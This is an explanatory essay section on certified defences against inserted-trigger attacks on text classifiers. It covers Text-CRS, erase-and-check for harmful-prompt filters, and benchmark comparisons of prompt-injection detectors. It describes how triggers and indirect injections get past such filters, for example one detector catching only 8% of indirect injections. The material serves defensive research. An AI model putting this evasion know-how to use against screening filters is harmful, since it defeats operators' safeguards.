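A later method, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), lets the deletion rate vary with the text. The paper reports that this increased the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more. In the CERT-ED results for AG News, for example, going from two edits to three added six orders of magnitude. An increase of 30 orders therefore corresponds to about five more edits, which would be a considerable improvement.

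### Why a certificate for insertion may not cover a trigger

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, also offer certificates against inserted words, using random noise in the embeddings. Their program shuffles the tokens, adds the noise and takes a vote over many such copies. The certificate requires the attacker's change to the embeddings to be smaller than

*R* = (*σ* / 2) × [ *Φ*⁻¹(*p*₁) − *Φ*⁻¹(*p*₂) ]

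where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels, and *Φ*⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With *σ* = 1 and a vote of 80% to 20%, *R* is about 0.84. A second condition limits how far the attacker can move the tokens in total.

For insertions, Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracies for BERT of 93.6% on AG News and 90.8% on IMDB at the lowest noise level, both within a percentage point of ordinary BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts. They give no radius for these figures, which therefore probably count every correctly labelled text with a certificate of any size. Their graphs show certified accuracy falling as the required radius grows.

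Huang and colleagues argue that these certificates do not cover arbitrary insertions. Text-CRS uses a fixed number of positions, so inserting a word at the start of a full 20-token text pushes the last token out. The other 19 tokens each move one place, and the new word counts as moving 19 places from the end to the front. The total movement is 38 places, but the second condition allows at most 20, even with a unanimous vote. By the same reasoning, no text longer than two tokens can have a certificate that covers every one-word insertion.

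Huang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their objection follows from the published conditions. A trigger at the start of a review causes this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues' method resisted some real insertions. On IMDB reviews altered by an attack that inserts synonyms, it gave certified correct answers for 86.2%, while ordinary BERT classified 0% correctly. But Zhang and colleagues had selected these reviews because the attack succeeded against ordinary BERT, so the result measures resistance to transferred attacks.

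### Erasing words and checking again

A simpler guarantee is possible when only one kind of mistake matters. A spammer, for example, wants spam to pass as ordinary mail but has no reason to make ordinary mail look like spam. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to filters that screen the prompts people submit to a language model, in a method called erase-and-check.

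The filter in erase-and-check is DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, fine-tuned to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on versions with some tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds three tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the versions will have exactly those tokens erased, which leaves the original prompt. The method is therefore certain to reject the altered prompt if the filter flags the original.

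The certified detection rate is at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, so measuring the guarantee doesn't require running an attack. DistilBERT flagged all 120 harmful test prompts. Llama 2, a general language model that Kumar and colleagues also tried as a filter, flagged 92% of a larger set.

The guarantee doesn't cover safe prompts, because the method rejects a prompt if even one version of it is flagged. Anyone can get a safe prompt rejected by adding a harmful request to it. Kumar and colleagues consider such an attack pointless, which is a reasonable view when the attacker is writing their own prompt. The method would not suit a film-review classifier, where an attacker might want to change the answer in either direction.

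The number of checks the filter must run depends on where the added tokens may be. The following counts are for a 20-token prompt with three added tokens, which the filter receives as 23 tokens.

| Possible position of the added tokens | Versions to check | Total |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| Together, anywhere | 1 + 23 + 22 + 21 | 67 |
| Scattered anywhere | 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 | 2,048 |

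A universal trigger is normally one unbroken phrase, so 67 checks would be enough even if the attacker could put it anywhere. With DistilBERT on an A100, checking a prompt for an unbroken phrase of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds, while checking for six scattered tokens took 28.11 seconds.

Checking more versions also gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. With unbroken phrases of 10 to 30 tokens, erase-and-check accepted 98.3% of safe prompts, rejecting two of 120. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from well below 1% to about 6%. Kumar and colleagues kept the rate low by including shortened safe prompts in the training data. But their safe prompts, generated with ChatGPT, included clearly harmless requests, such as describing the life of Marie Curie or explaining supply and demand. A filter facing more ambiguous prompts would probably raise more false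 alarms.

The guarantee is so strong because one flagged version is enough. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over versions shortened from the end. If the program erased up to 20 tokens, a vote could certify detection against at most ten added tokens, whereas erase-and-check covers all 20.

Without the erasing step, attacked prompts could defeat DistilBERT completely. Faster versions of erase-and-check had no guarantee, but checking a random 30% of each prompt's shortened versions still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt.

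### How well pretrained filters work in practice

Companies and researchers use small pretrained classifiers to screen what reaches a language model. Many of these classifiers check for prompt injection, which is text written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In an indirect injection, the text is hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page.

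Pretrained filters are attractive because they are fast. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that its filter, which has 184 million parameters, takes 11.6 milliseconds per check on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. According to *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026), a language model typically takes more than 500 milliseconds to respond, so such a filter would add about 2% to the wait. Combining several classifiers takes longer. The system in *Gate AI* (2026) had a median delay of 53 milliseconds, but one request in twenty took at least 571 milliseconds.

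Developers' accuracy figures are harder to rely on. Semalith's developers report that it raised no false alarms on 208 harmless prompts from a public test set, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 96% of them. They also report that Llama Guard 3, a Meta model 44 times Semalith's size, outperformed Semalith on most tests of general harmful content but missed most subtle injections. A filter can therefore score very well or very badly depending on which kind of harm the test contains.

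Gate AI used the same threshold on every benchmark, which is closer to real use than choosing the best threshold for each. Its developers acknowledge that the pretrained models inside the system may have seen the benchmark texts during pretraining, which could inflate the results.

Two detectors built on the base version of DeBERTa, one from ProtectAI and one from Deepset, show how much the choice of test matters. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* tested them on 15 injections and 20 harmless inputs. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used a much larger collection to test how well detectors handle unfamiliar kinds of data.

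| Detector | Small test: attacks caught | Small test: false alarms | Larger test: attacks caught | Larger test: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 93% | 0% | 8% of indirect injections | 4.2% |
| Deepset | 100% | 30% | 99.8% | 82.4% |

ProtectAI's detector was the best of three in the small test but missed nearly all the indirect injections in the larger one. In a third test, cited in *CourtGuard* (2025), it scored 65.2%, compared with 97.6% for Sentinel, a detector developed by the company that created the benchmark. Deepset's detector raised too many false alarms in both tests shown in the table. The larger test deserves more weight than the one with 35 inputs, although *When Benchmarks Lie* also promotes its own detector.

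The problem remains when a general language model is the judge. In the same paper, rewording the judge's instructions raised its detection rate for indirect injections from 11% to 93%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

A developer could add erase-and-check to any of these filters, but it would guarantee detection only of attacks that the filter already catches without a trigger. If ProtectAI's detector catches 8% of indirect injections, erase-and-check can certify detection of only about 8% of them after an attacker adds a trigger. It also can't reduce false alarms, because it always checks the whole input first. The delay grows with the length of the input. Allowing for an unbroken three-token phrase in a 256-token prompt requires 766 checks, which would take about nine seconds at Semalith's speed if run one at a time.
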